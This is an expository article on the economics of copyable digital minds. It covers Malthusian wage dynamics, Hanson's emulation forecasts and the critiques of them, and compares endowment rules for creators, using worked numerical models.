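# Subsistence-only endowment rules and the Malthusian equilibrium among digital minds

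## Copyable minds, running costs and the Malthusian equilibrium

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware instead of a biological brain. Nobody has yet shown that one exists. Since the 1990s, a few economists and philosophers have asked what would happen to wages if people could copy such minds as easily as they copy other software. A common answer is that the number of minds would grow until most of them earned just enough to pay for their own hardware and power. This answer is based on an argument about human population that the English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus first published in 1798, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. One possible remedy is to require whoever creates a mind to provide for it first. It is unclear how much provision would be enough, or whether any amount would change the outcome.

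### Digital minds and emulations

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss machine minds that have conscious experiences and desires and can reason and decide for themselves. They argue that the interests of such minds could matter in their own right. Such a mind might not be based on any human, whereas an emulation is a digital mind that engineers make by modelling a particular human brain in software.

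In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) calls an emulation an "upload" and compares making one to porting a program. A programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding how it works, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers with good models of synapses and brain cells could rebuild a scanned brain unit by unit without understanding how the whole brain thinks. Hanson grants that some people will doubt whether an upload feels anything. The economic argument doesn't depend on resolving that doubt, since a mind that felt nothing would still compete for work, but the moral questions arise only if digital minds have interests of their own.

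Human emulation is still a long way off. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the task into recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and running the resulting model in some kind of body. No method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said it had connected an emulated fruit fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the emulation has over 125,000 neurons and that the company's long-term goal is to emulate a human brain.

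According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, the simulated fly's brain map showed which cell connects to which and how many times, but the modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure it cell by cell. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is more hopeful and puts the first human brain on a computer "likely in the next few decades". The date makes little difference to the economic argument, which applies once minds can be copied.

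### What copying involves, and what a mind costs to run

On Hanson's account, a technician copies an emulation by reading out the state of the emulated brain and writing it to other hardware while the original keeps running. The two minds are identical at first and grow apart as their experiences differ. The copy starts with the original's skills, so a copied contract lawyer can practise immediately, without a childhood or schooling.

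Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact duplicate is a new person or the same person running twice. The answer hardly matters for counting workers, because each copy occupies its own hardware and does its own work, so each counts as one mind. A mind's creator is the person, firm or digital mind that made it. A lineage is a mind and all the copies that descend from it.

A digital mind's running cost is the yearly cost of its hardware, energy and upkeep. The yearly hardware cost is the purchase price spread over the machine's working life. Energy includes power for both computing and cooling. Upkeep covers repairs, replacement parts and the space the machine occupies.

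Estimates of what it would cost to run a digital mind are guesswork. Hanson assumed, for illustration, that a brain model running at human speed needs 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. Shulman and Bostrom cite a later estimate that doubling a mind's speed would nearly double the hardware budget, up to speeds well beyond human speed, so any estimate of running cost applies only to a particular speed. They also expect hardware prices to fall until supporting a digital mind costs far less than supporting a human brain and body.

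A subsistence income covers only a mind's running cost. A mind that earns less, and has no savings or patron, loses the hardware it runs on. Hanson describes a copy that runs out of money and faces eviction from its brain.

### Three rules for creators

An endowment is the wealth that a creator must set aside for a new mind before creating it. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar requirement in a thought experiment. They suggest that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, societies would probably restrict reproduction, perhaps by making prospective parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. How large the bond should be is an open question, with three answers worth comparing.

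- A **subsistence-only rule** permits creation once someone has covered the new mind's running cost.
- A **sufficiency rule** permits creation only if the creator assures the new mind a fixed income above running cost.
- An **equal-share rule** requires the creator to give each new mind a share of wealth equal to the average per mind.

The baseline for all three is free copying, where no law restrains a creator and the only limit is whether another copy pays.

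### Malthus's mechanism

The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, reduces the mechanism to three assumptions: a society's birth rate rises with material living standards, its death rate falls with them, and living standards fall as population grows. The first two assumptions imply that births and deaths balance at one income. Economists often call this the subsistence income, but "balancing level" is a safer name because "subsistence" can be confused with an income that barely keeps someone alive.

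If income starts above the balancing level, births exceed deaths and the population grows. More people then work the same land, each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and the wage falls. This continues until income returns to the level where births equal deaths. If income starts below that level, deaths exceed births, the survivors have more land each, and the wage recovers.

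The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which rests on the law of diminishing returns. When one input to production is fixed, each addition of another input raises output by less and less. Clark gives the example of a farmer alone on fifty acres, who does best to let cattle roam. With a second worker, he can keep milk cows. With several more, he can plough and grow grain, and with many more, he can garden the land intensively. Total output rises at each stage, but output per worker falls. The marginal product of labour is the output that one more worker adds, and employers in a competitive labour market pay a wage equal to it.

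In a textbook example from CORE Econ's *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits*, 200 farmers on a given area of land each produce 855 kilograms of grain. The subsistence level in this imaginary economy is 500 kilograms, so the land can support more farmers, and each one added lowers average output towards 500.

Better technology therefore does not raise incomes in the long run. The income at which births equal deaths depends on how each responds to income, and a better plough changes neither response. The plough raises income for a while, but the population then grows until income falls back to its old level. Clark holds that this describes every human society before about 1800. Other historians dispute this. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, calls Clark's Malthusianism "at times more evangelical than empirical".

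The 1807 edition of Malthus's *Essay on Population* describes two kinds of check that keep a population within its available means, preventive and positive. Positive checks work through deaths. They include famine, which Malthus thought was rarely the immediate cause, and the diseases and hardships that weaken people long before they starve. The preventive check is a fall in births when people lack the means to raise children. In Malthus's day, its main form was delaying marriage out of prudence.

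In the preface to his second edition, Malthus wrote that he now recognised a check on population that was neither vice nor misery. He called this moral restraint, by which he meant prudently delaying marriage and remaining chaste in the meantime. A population can thus stay within its means through restraint, without anyone starving.

Both checks have counterparts among digital minds. The preventive check operates when a creator declines to make a copy that could not earn enough to cover its running costs. The positive check operates when a mind can no longer pay those costs and its host switches it off. Unlike human parents, creators know a copy's skills exactly and can look up what those skills currently earn. In principle, the preventive check could therefore limit the population with few shutdowns. The exceptions would be when wages fell after a copy was already running, or when a creator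 took a chance on a copy that might not earn enough.

### Why the level need not be bare survival

The balancing level can be well above bare subsistence, and it can change over time. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so by definition income was at the balancing level both times. Clark reports that an unskilled farm labourer's daily wage was equivalent to about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650. Even the lower wage was more than four times the two pounds a day that would have kept him alive and fit for work.

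Customs can account for part of such differences. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo defined the "natural price" of labour as the wage that lets workers maintain their numbers without increase or decrease, and said it "essentially depends on the habits and customs of the people". He thought an English labourer would consider his wages too low to support a family if they bought only potatoes and a mud cabin, though people in some other countries married and had children on no more. Ricardo therefore hoped the labouring classes would acquire a taste for comforts, since he could think of no better security against overpopulation. A sufficiency rule would try to provide that security by law.

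Digital minds cannot survive on less than their running cost. If their creators shared a custom of never making a copy that would earn less than twice that cost, population growth would stop when earnings fell to that higher level. Hanson distinguishes the limit set by what minds will accept from the limit set by what they can survive on, and he expects the first not to last because copying favours whoever accepts least.

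A Malthusian equilibrium is a state in which population grows whenever income exceeds some level, so that income returns to that level. Whether that level is the cost of running a mind or something higher depends on the minds' creators and on any rules that bind them.

Wages can also take a long time to return to their natural rate. Ricardo allowed that they might stay above it "for an indefinite period" in a society whose capital kept growing. Bostrom makes the same point about the modern world in *The Future of Humanity*. Average income rises only if the economy grows faster than the population, and when he wrote, in 2009, the world economy had been growing by about 3 percent a year and the population by just over 1 percent. Digital minds can be copied as fast as factories can make the hardware, whereas raising a human worker takes decades, and Bostrom concludes that a Malthusian situation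 "could quickly arise unless reproduction were limited".

### A worked example

A small model makes the mechanism easier to follow. Nobody has measured an economy of digital minds, so the figures are illustrative, chosen only to keep the arithmetic in round numbers.

Let N be the number of minds, all equally able and all working. Measure everything in units of running cost, so that keeping one mind going for a year costs 1. The minds work with a fixed stock of land and energy sites, and their yearly output is

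output = 200√N.

The square root builds in diminishing returns, because four times as many minds produce only twice as much. The wage is the marginal product, which is the slope of the output curve:

wage = 100/√N.

The owners are the people, firms or minds that hold the fixed resources. They receive whatever is left after wages, which in this model is always half of output.

Begin with 100 minds. Output is 2,000 and the wage is 10, ten times what a mind costs to run. Anyone who can raise the money for hardware has a reason to make a copy, and the copy has income to spare. Copying therefore continues. At 2,500 minds the wage is down to 2, which still leaves a margin. Copying stops when the wage equals running cost:

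100/√N = 1, so √N = 100 and N = 10,000.

One more mind would now add slightly less than 1 to output and cost 1 to run. Total output is 20,000, of which 10,000 goes to wages and 10,000 to the owners.

Suppose next that an invention doubles productivity, so that output becomes 400√N and the wage becomes 200/√N. With 10,000 minds, the wage rises from 1 to 2. A copy now earns more than it costs to run, so creators make more copies until the wage falls back to 1, at 40,000 minds.

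| Stage | Minds | Output | Wage | Total wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Copying under way | 2,500 | 10,000 | 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Copying stops | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Productivity doubles | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Copying stops again | 40,000 | 80,000 | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Doubling productivity has quadrupled output, the number of minds and the owners' income. A mind that lived through the whole episode would have earned a good wage only between the rise in productivity and the arrival of the new copies.

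Cheaper hardware lowers the equilibrium wage. If productivity is at its original level and running cost falls from 1 to 0.5, copying continues until the wage is also 0.5, which happens at 40,000 minds. Each mind can still cover its running cost, but the wage is too low for anyone with a higher cost of living. Shulman and Bostrom warn that wages that sustain the newest digital minds may be too low for humans, or for older digital minds on less efficient hardware.

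Among other things, the model leaves out that real minds would differ in skill, that hardware would become more expensive if everyone wanted it at once, and that some resources can expand. If new land and energy sites became available as fast as new minds did, wages would not have to fall. Shulman and Bostrom link their warning about wages to the stage at which natural resources become the limiting factor.

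### The wage, the typical income and the average income

Claims about poverty and plenty among digital minds often refer to different kinds of income, so they don't address the same question. The wage is what a mind receives for its work. A typical mind's income is the median income from all sources. Average income is total output divided by the number of minds, including everything the owners receive.

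Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 minds own all the land and energy sites when copying stops. Each owner receives 100 from its property and 1 from its work, while each of the other 9,900 minds receives only the 1 from work. The wage and the typical income are both 1, but the average income is 2, which is twice the running cost of a mind, even though 99 in every 100 minds receive only enough to cover that cost. If the owners were instead 100 humans who did no work, the average across the humans and the 10,000 minds would be about 1.98.

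Clark finds the same gap in farming societies. Rents and returns on capital made up perhaps half of all income, so an elite that took all of these could double income per head compared with a state of complete equality, while the landless labourer lived no better. Ricardo held that as population grew, the labourer's condition would generally decline and the landlord's would always improve. In the model, the wage falls from 10 to 1 between the first stage and the third, while the owners' income rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Hanson's forecast that copying would cut wages and increase total wealth is therefore consistent.

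Typical income can also differ from the wage, and endowment rules affect the difference. A mind that earns 1 and draws 0.5 a year from an endowment lives on 1.5. Debt reduces income below the wage. Hanson points out that where wages are well above the minimum, a copy might accept a negative endowment, borrowing the price of its own hardware and repaying the loan from its earnings. At a wage of 2, a mind that repays 0.8 a year has 1.2 left. A rule could therefore make most minds better off even if the wage stays at running cost, or fail to help them even when the wage is high.

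Income is also a poor guide to how well a digital mind's life goes. Shulman and Bostrom note that such a mind need not suffer disease, pollution or ageing, that virtual goods may meet its needs cheaply, and that its makers might design it to enjoy far more than people do. Much would depend on what the running cost covers. A mind on a subsistence income could afford a pleasant virtual house that takes almost no computing power, but it could not build up a reserve. If its wage fell to 0.9 of the running cost for a year, it could not pay for its hardware.

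## Why free copying is expected to push wages down to running cost

The worked example took it for granted that creators would go on making copies as long as a copy could earn more than it cost to run. Robin Hanson has argued for that assumption since 1994. Set out in full, his forecast needs six premises:

1. Copies are cheap to make and can work productively at once.
2. Copies are close substitutes for the workers who already do the job.
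3. Factories can build the hardware in large quantities.
4. Someone will finance a copy whenever the wage exceeds running cost.
5. At least a few capable minds will agree to be copied.
6. Nobody prevents it.

If all six hold, any wage above running cost attracts more copies, and the wage falls until another copy no longer pays.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson starts with an emulation who works as a contract lawyer and gets an offer from someone to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind whether there are more minds like her, and she will keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That would depend on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any wealth it started with, covered some minimum standard of living.

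Suppose contract lawyers earn eight times their running cost, and one of them is willing to work for as little as 1.5 times. She accepts an offer to be copied, and her copies accept similar offers because they share her minimum. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage, and copying stops only when the wage gets close to 1.5 times running cost. By then, lawyers who wanted more have lost their work, and her copies make up a large fraction of a larger pool of contract lawyers.

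The other lawyers' refusal makes no difference, because a copyable person who will work for very little can fill every job, rather than just one as in an ordinary labour market. Hanson concedes that most emulations might reject the lawyer's reasoning, but his argument needs only a few to accept it. In a footnote, he defines "a few" as enough that they can't conspire to keep their wages high.

The earlier model shows why the footnote is there. Suppose a single lineage controlled all copying in that economy and wanted the largest possible surplus of wages over running costs. It would stop at 2,500 minds, where the wage is 2 and the surplus is 2,500. Beyond that point, each extra copy would lower the earnings of the existing members by more than it added. Now let several equal lineages compete, each choosing its own number of copies while taking the others' numbers as given:

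| Competing lineages | Total minds | Wage (running cost = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 5,625 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 8,100 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 9,025 | 1.05 |

Adding a second lineage cuts the margin between wages and running cost by two-thirds, and with ten lineages the margin nearly disappears. A single lineage would also lose its margin if its members made copies independently, because each member would gain from a new copy while the others bore most of the fall in wages.

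Some lineages might succeed in limiting their own copying. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could spend heavily on improving its members' skills and then limit their numbers to earn back the expense, without needing patents or copyright to stop members from copying themselves. This works only while no rival has the same skills, so it would not help contract lawyers if several of them were willing to be copied.

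### The wage formula in *The Age of Em*

Hanson developed the scenario in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. While he was writing it, he gave a formula for wages in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. Once factories can make suitable computers quickly, he said, the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of three things:

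- the cost of renting and running the hardware for one mind
- the cost of training a mind for the job, divided by the number of trained copies
- whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive minds to compete for that type of job.

The second item depends heavily on how many copies share the training cost. Suppose that running a copy costs 1 a year, training costs 50, and each copy works for ten years. Training then adds 0.5 a year to the wage if ten copies share its cost, but only 0.0005 if 10,000 do. A common occupation would therefore pay almost exactly running cost, while a rare one could pay noticeably more.

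The third item matters when a trade is so small that a second entrant might not recover the cost of training. The first mind to train can then charge more than its costs, up to the point where the margin would attract a competitor.

Hanson also expected competition to lower the hardware cost of an hour's work. He told io9 that a copy that works eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware time per working hour as one that works eight hours and rests for sixteen. He thought the saving was large enough that most workers would be short-lived copies. If so, the wage could settle below what a mind needs to keep running overnight, and a mind that wanted to continue would need other income.

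### Hanson's growth model

The 1994 essay has no equations. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, supplied some by adding machine workers to a standard model of economic growth. Output Y depends on technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ.

Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to one input. With α = 0.25, for example, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input produces less than twice the output.

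Hanson assumed that the human population and technology grow at fixed rates, that capital never wears out, and that new machines start work the moment someone buys them. Investors demand a constant rate of interest and move their money until no type of capital pays better than another. In the model, a machine worker costs the same as an ordinary computer, so once investors are buying both, both must earn the same return. That fixes the wage:

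wage = (interest rate + yearly rate at which computer prices fall) × computer price.

The formula includes the falling price because an investor who waits can buy the same machine for less, so a machine bought today must earn enough to make up the difference. At an interest rate of 10 percent, with computer prices halving every two years, a machine that costs 100 must earn about 45 a year at first. As long as the interest rate and the rate of price decline stay the same, the wage falls exactly as fast as the price of computers.

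For his main estimate, Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, technology grows by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years.

| | Before machine workers | With machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months |
| Wages | rise by about 2.8% a year | halve every two years |
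| Number of workers | grows by 1.5% a year | doubles about every ten months |

The first two rows are Hanson's results, and the other two follow from his equations and figures. To support such fast growth, he cited his own projection from historical trends that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. He said the uncertainty was large, and no such shift has happened.

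In this model, a machine worker's wage always equals the yearly cost of the machine it runs on, and both halve every two years, measured in goods. Machine workers therefore always earn just enough to keep running, though the wage may become too low for humans to live on. Humans could still get richer if they kept a constant share of the capital.

Hanson also considered a version of this model in which customers insist that humans do some of the work. Human wages can then keep rising with the economy. If the work reserved for humans had an exponent of 0.05, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

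A more detailed version divides the economy into many types of job, each of which becomes more valuable when the others are done well. Computers first take the jobs where humans have the smallest advantage. Human wages rise while computers do few jobs and can fall once computers do most of them. Hanson used this version to reconcile the forecast that machines will eventually lower wages with two centuries in which they mostly raised them.

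### The race between copying and growth

Wages need not fall if technology or capital grows quickly enough. Suppose that the number of minds doubles every day and total wealth doubles every 30 days, which is close to the one-month doubling time that Hanson adopts in *The Age of Em*. After ten days:

- the number of minds has risen by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024
- wealth has risen by a factor of 2^(10/30), or about 1.26
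- wealth per mind is 1.26/1,024 of its original level, or about 0.12 percent.

If wages fell in proportion, they too would be at 0.12 percent of their starting level. Even if wealth doubled every two days, wealth per mind would still fall to about 3 percent of its starting level after ten days.

But creators copying for profit would stop long before the tenth day. If the wage began at ten times running cost and fell in line with wealth per mind, it would reach running cost after about three and a half days, after which another copy would lose money. A fall to 0.12 percent would be possible only if wages started at more than 800 times running cost, or if someone paid for copies that couldn't support themselves. Once the wage has reached running cost, the population can grow only as fast as the economy allows.

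In a mailing-list exchange about overpopulation, Hanson (1998) argued that the forecast of subsistence wages doesn't depend on exactly how fast the population could physically grow, as long as it could grow fast enough. Expensive hardware would mean fewer minds and cheap hardware would mean more, but he expected subsistence wages either way.

So wages stay up only if productivity grows fast enough to offset the fastest rate at which anyone can add minds. In the earlier model, the wage is proportional to productivity divided by the square root of the number of minds, so productivity must rise by 41 percent each time the number of minds doubles to keep the wage from falling.

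Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks something like this could happen for many years. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task, to speed up research as well as add workers. But he doubts that technology can improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, he argues, land and energy become the limiting factors and wages fall. He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These estimates are for humans, whom he expects to cost more to sustain than machines.

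Settling space would not remove the limit either. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time. Multiplying the time by ten multiplies the volume by at most a thousand, but a population that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow that expansion.

### What slows copying down

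No population of minds could double every day for long, because factories can't double their output of hardware that fast. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson supports his one-month figure with the example of existing 3D printers, which can print about half of their own parts in about three days. If the other half took just as long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if the other half took ten times as long, it would need five weeks.

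The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib, called the monthly doubling of the world economy its "single craziest claim". He thinks hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent it, from zoning laws to shortages of key natural resources. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

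Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have said the same before farming and industry. Obstacles delayed both, but growth sped up enormously once each arrived. His book is about what happens once the obstacles are gone. In a second post on *The Age of Em*, Caplan answered that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", and that even if emulations existed, one in a million would be a generous estimate of its probability.

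Caplan has the better case on the growth rate, since a 3D printer that copies itself in five weeks is weak evidence of how quickly an economy could duplicate its mines, power stations and chip factories. But the wage forecast doesn't depend on monthly doubling. Construction bottlenecks would slow the growth of both wealth and population, and wages would still fall if minds multiplied faster than the things they work with. In a 2011 Econlib post, Caplan agreed with Hanson that intelligent machines would drive wages down to subsistence for humans and robots alike, while humans stayed rich because they owned land, capital and robots. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who expected growing human populations to become richer.

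Present-day computing gives a rough idea of the hardware limit on copying. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million AI agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. A human emulation might need much more computing power than one of these agents. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review, treats the cost of running one human-equivalent worker as what determines how fast a digital workforce can grow. It finds explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices if matching a brain takes 10^16 operations per second, but expects the cost to fall.

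Jobs also take time to learn. A copied lawyer who knows contract law must still learn her new firm's clients and habits. Hanson notes that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, and early emulations would mostly have human colleagues, so running an emulation at many times human speed would waste expensive hardware. Early emulations would also lack ordinary bodies, so he expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. A family of near-identical minds might also do poorly in creative work. These limits weaken the premise that copies are productive at once, especially in the first years, before emulations have learned the work and begun to train one another.

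While hardware is scarce, wages can stay high without making most minds better off. Suppose a machine costs 1 a year to build and operate, a mind running on it can earn 5, and there aren't enough machines for everyone who wants to run a copy. Creators bid against each other, and the rent for a machine rises towards 5. Shulman likewise says that creators would make copies until the price of computing had been "bid up to equal plummeting wages". A mind that rents its hardware ends up with nothing to spare, even though the wage has hardly moved, because the other 4 goes to whoever owns the machine, which could be the mind itself.

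### Whether more minds must mean lower wages

Some economists doubt that intelligent machines would compete with workers. In remarks reproduced in *Superintelligence 17*, Tyler Cowen predicts that smart machines "will always be complements and not substitutes". His example is a doctor whose work sounded to him like that of a therapist, friend and motivational coach. He expects people who are good at working with machines to become very rich and employ others as something like personal servants, who would also earn a fair amount.

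Cowen's argument gives little reason to expect digital minds to earn more than their running cost, though he may be right about humans. A copy of a contract lawyer can do exactly what the original does. Even if humans kept well-paid work that no machine could do, the copies would still compete with each other for the rest. If copies could do the human work too, humans would earn a premium only as long as customers cared who did it.

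Economists have since tried to pin down when full automation lowers wages. Philip Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, finds that the answer depends mainly on two things. One is whether machines replace workers perfectly, or whether people still add something even though machines could produce everything without them. The other is what happens to output when labour and capital both double. If technology improves machines in general, without favouring one use of them over another, wages change as follows:

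| When labour and capital double, output | People still add something | Machines replace workers perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | rise or fall | fall |
| doubles | rise | rise or fall |
| more than doubles | rise | rise |

Wages reliably fall only when machines are perfect substitutes and something else, such as land, is in fixed supply. The earlier model of 10,000 minds assumed both conditions, so it illustrates the Malthusian result but does not show that a real economy would produce it.

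Trammell argues that a machine that does a person's job for the price of a little electricity need not reduce that person's pay. If every input can expand together, adding robots is like adding people. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools produce twice as much, and each can earn as much as before. Natural resources currently receive a small share of income, so he considers this a reasonable approximation for conditions close to today's. Barnett's forecast is about a later stage, when the fixed resources have become scarce. The two views are compatible, and much of the disagreement about wages is about how far off that stage is.

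Trammell also describes how wages can fall even when no resource is in fixed supply. Firms can put capital into tools for workers or into production that needs no workers. If the second use improves much faster, firms move their capital to it, workers have fewer tools, and wages can fall towards zero.

Restrepo's (2025) model of an economy with AGI, in *We Won't be Missed*, has a more cheerful result for humans. It assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work and that computing power grows without limit. In the model, machines take over all the work that growth depends on. A worker whose skills compete with theirs is then paid the value of the computing power needed to do the same job, because employing a person saves that much computing power. Average wages end up higher than before AGI, although labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

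For digital minds, the same result implies a subsistence income. Suppose a job takes computing power worth $100,000 a year. A human who does it earns $100,000 and spends it on food, housing and whatever else she likes. A digital mind that uses that much computing power to do the job earns the same amount but owes all of it for its hardware. Restrepo's high wages and Hanson's subsistence wages can therefore occur in the same economy.

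The principle of comparative advantage, that two parties gain by trading even if one is better at everything, doesn't change this. Some economists infer from it that humans will always have work. Barnett grants this but notes that the principle sets no lower limit on their wages. Restrepo adds that when one trading partner is very large, it can produce both kinds of goods itself, and its costs then set the prices for both.

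Other recent models turn on the same question of substitution, again for human workers:

- *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek and Suh, finds that automation raises wages at first and that wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. Trammell objects to their estimate of how low wages would end up, because a different but equally reasonable way of modelling perfect substitution could give almost any answer.
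- *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would currently raise average wages, even as labour's share of income fell.
- In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages rise if AI complements labour and fall if it is a perfect substitute. Output per worker rises in both cases.
- In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the wage for work that AI can do equals the price of the AI input for as long as firms use both.
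- *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that long-run wages can stagnate even when tasks complement each other, because the economy then shifts towards tasks that lack data, including those that people do.

The estimates of rising wages come from economies in which people still do some work more cheaply than machines can. Copying removes that advantage for the copied mind, whatever its effect on everyone else.

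### Whether enough minds would agree

Wages could stop falling while still above running cost if almost no capable, versatile emulation thought copies were worth making at the going wage. Hanson calls this a values limit. He concedes that few people today who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence pay, but he expects copying to favour those few.

Even before any such selection, the limit depends on the minds in each trade willing to work for the least. If only one qualified lawyer in 100,000 would agree to be copied for a wage of 1.2 times the copy's running cost, a profession of a million would still contain ten such lawyers. They would also need to be scanned and be good enough at the job to compete. In small or very demanding trades, it's possible that nobody would meet all these conditions, and wages could stay well above running cost.

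In his Econlib review, Caplan asks why most emulations wouldn't be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. He thinks creators would look for such people from the start. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he adds that the entire analysis depends on who gets emulated. If creators copied such people and treated them as slaves, he says, at least 90 percent of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong. Hanson doesn't think docility matters much to most of the book. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably like people today.

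Caplan's criticism strengthens the forecast for wages. Creators who chose docile minds could easily find some that would accept running cost, and creators who could compel their copies to work wouldn't need their agreement. Hanson and Caplan disagree about whether compulsion would be profitable. Hanson thinks pain motivates people only in routine physical work, and that the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, who don't work under threat. Caplan replies in his second post that those people are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists were not and still produced a bomb quickly. Whether or not compulsion is profitable, a copy would receive no more than its running cost, or would receive nothing while its owner paid for the hardware.

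The remaining premise is that nobody prevents copying. Hanson expected strong political opposition to emulations and thought governments might ban or severely restrict copying. He also told io9 that minimum wages could raise pay, but that the further they rose above the market level, the more eagerly businesses would evade them by running hidden copies. An endowment rule regulates the creation of a mind instead of its later wages, so its effect depends on how much the creator must provide.

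## What a subsistence-only rule allows

A subsistence-only rule lets anyone create a mind once they have covered its running cost. A law could treat the cost as covered when the creator points to the wages the mind will earn, promises to make up any shortfall in those wages, or hands over enough capital to pay the running cost whether or not the mind works. These versions of the rule lead to very different results.

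We can use the earlier model to measure the difference. In that model, N minds produce output of 200√N and each earns a wage of 100/√N. Wages therefore total half of output, and the owners of land and energy sites receive the other half. We assume that every creator obeys the rule and that no mind starts out in debt.

### Three meanings of "cover"

If only expected wages count, a creator may make a copy as long as the wage is at least 1. Creators who copy for profit would stop there anyway, so the population still reaches 10,000 and each mind has an income of 1. The rule restrains only creators with other motives, such as a mind that enjoys the company of its copies and would gladly support them. It seems odd to forbid a rich creator from making a mind she can afford to keep, so a law would probably count her money too.

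If wages and the creator's top-up both count, the population depends on how much owners will spend on minds that can't support themselves. With N minds, wages fall short of running costs by N − 100√N in total, and the owners' income is 100√N. Owners who want as many minds as possible can keep adding them until the shortfall uses up everything they receive:

N − 100√N = 100√N, so √N = 200 and N = 40,000.

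If owners spend all their income on top-ups, the economy supports 40,000 minds at a wage of 0.5, and each mind needs a top-up of 0.5 to cover its running cost of 1. Output is 40,000, exactly what these minds cost to run, so no rule could support a larger population. Few owners would give up all their income. If they spent half of it on top-ups, there would be 22,500 minds at a wage of 0.67. If they spent only a tenth, there would be 12,100 minds at a wage of 0.91, which is still below running cost.

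If only capital counts, the creator must give the new mind wealth that yields 1 a year, which is an endowment of 20 at an interest rate of 5 percent. Owners who turn all their income into such endowments can provide for 10,000 minds, the solution to N = 100√N. Each mind then receives 1 a year from its endowment and keeps its wage of 1.

| What counts as cover | Minds | Wage | Top-up or endowment income | Total income |
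|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wages only | 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wages and top-ups | 40,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Capital only | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows assume that owners spend everything on creating minds. Less generous owners would make the capital-only result better for the minds that exist. If owners gave away only half their income, there would be 2,500 minds, each with a wage of 2 and a total income of 3. A creator who cared only about profit would make no minds unless they could repay her.

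Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest a capital-only rule under which a creator would set aside enough money to guarantee the new mind an adequate quality of life "without further transfers". This standard is more generous than covering only running costs, but they too want the money in place before the mind exists.

### Who would pay for minds that can't support themselves

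The population of 40,000 requires owners who are unusually keen to create minds. Hanson doubts that such owners would stay important. He argues that emulations that "go wild in copying" because they like having many copies would become more numerous for a while but lose out in the long term in both wealth and numbers. In the model, owners who spend everything on top-ups save nothing, so they would fall behind owners who invest.

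Political influence could be a more durable motive. Bostrom and colleagues note that if every digital mind has a vote, and copies vote like their originals, then anyone who can afford copies can buy influence. Under the top-up version of the rule, with 12,100 minds, an extra voter costs its creator only 0.09 a year, because the voter earns the rest of its subsistence. Under the capital-only version, the creator would have to give up 20 in capital for each vote.

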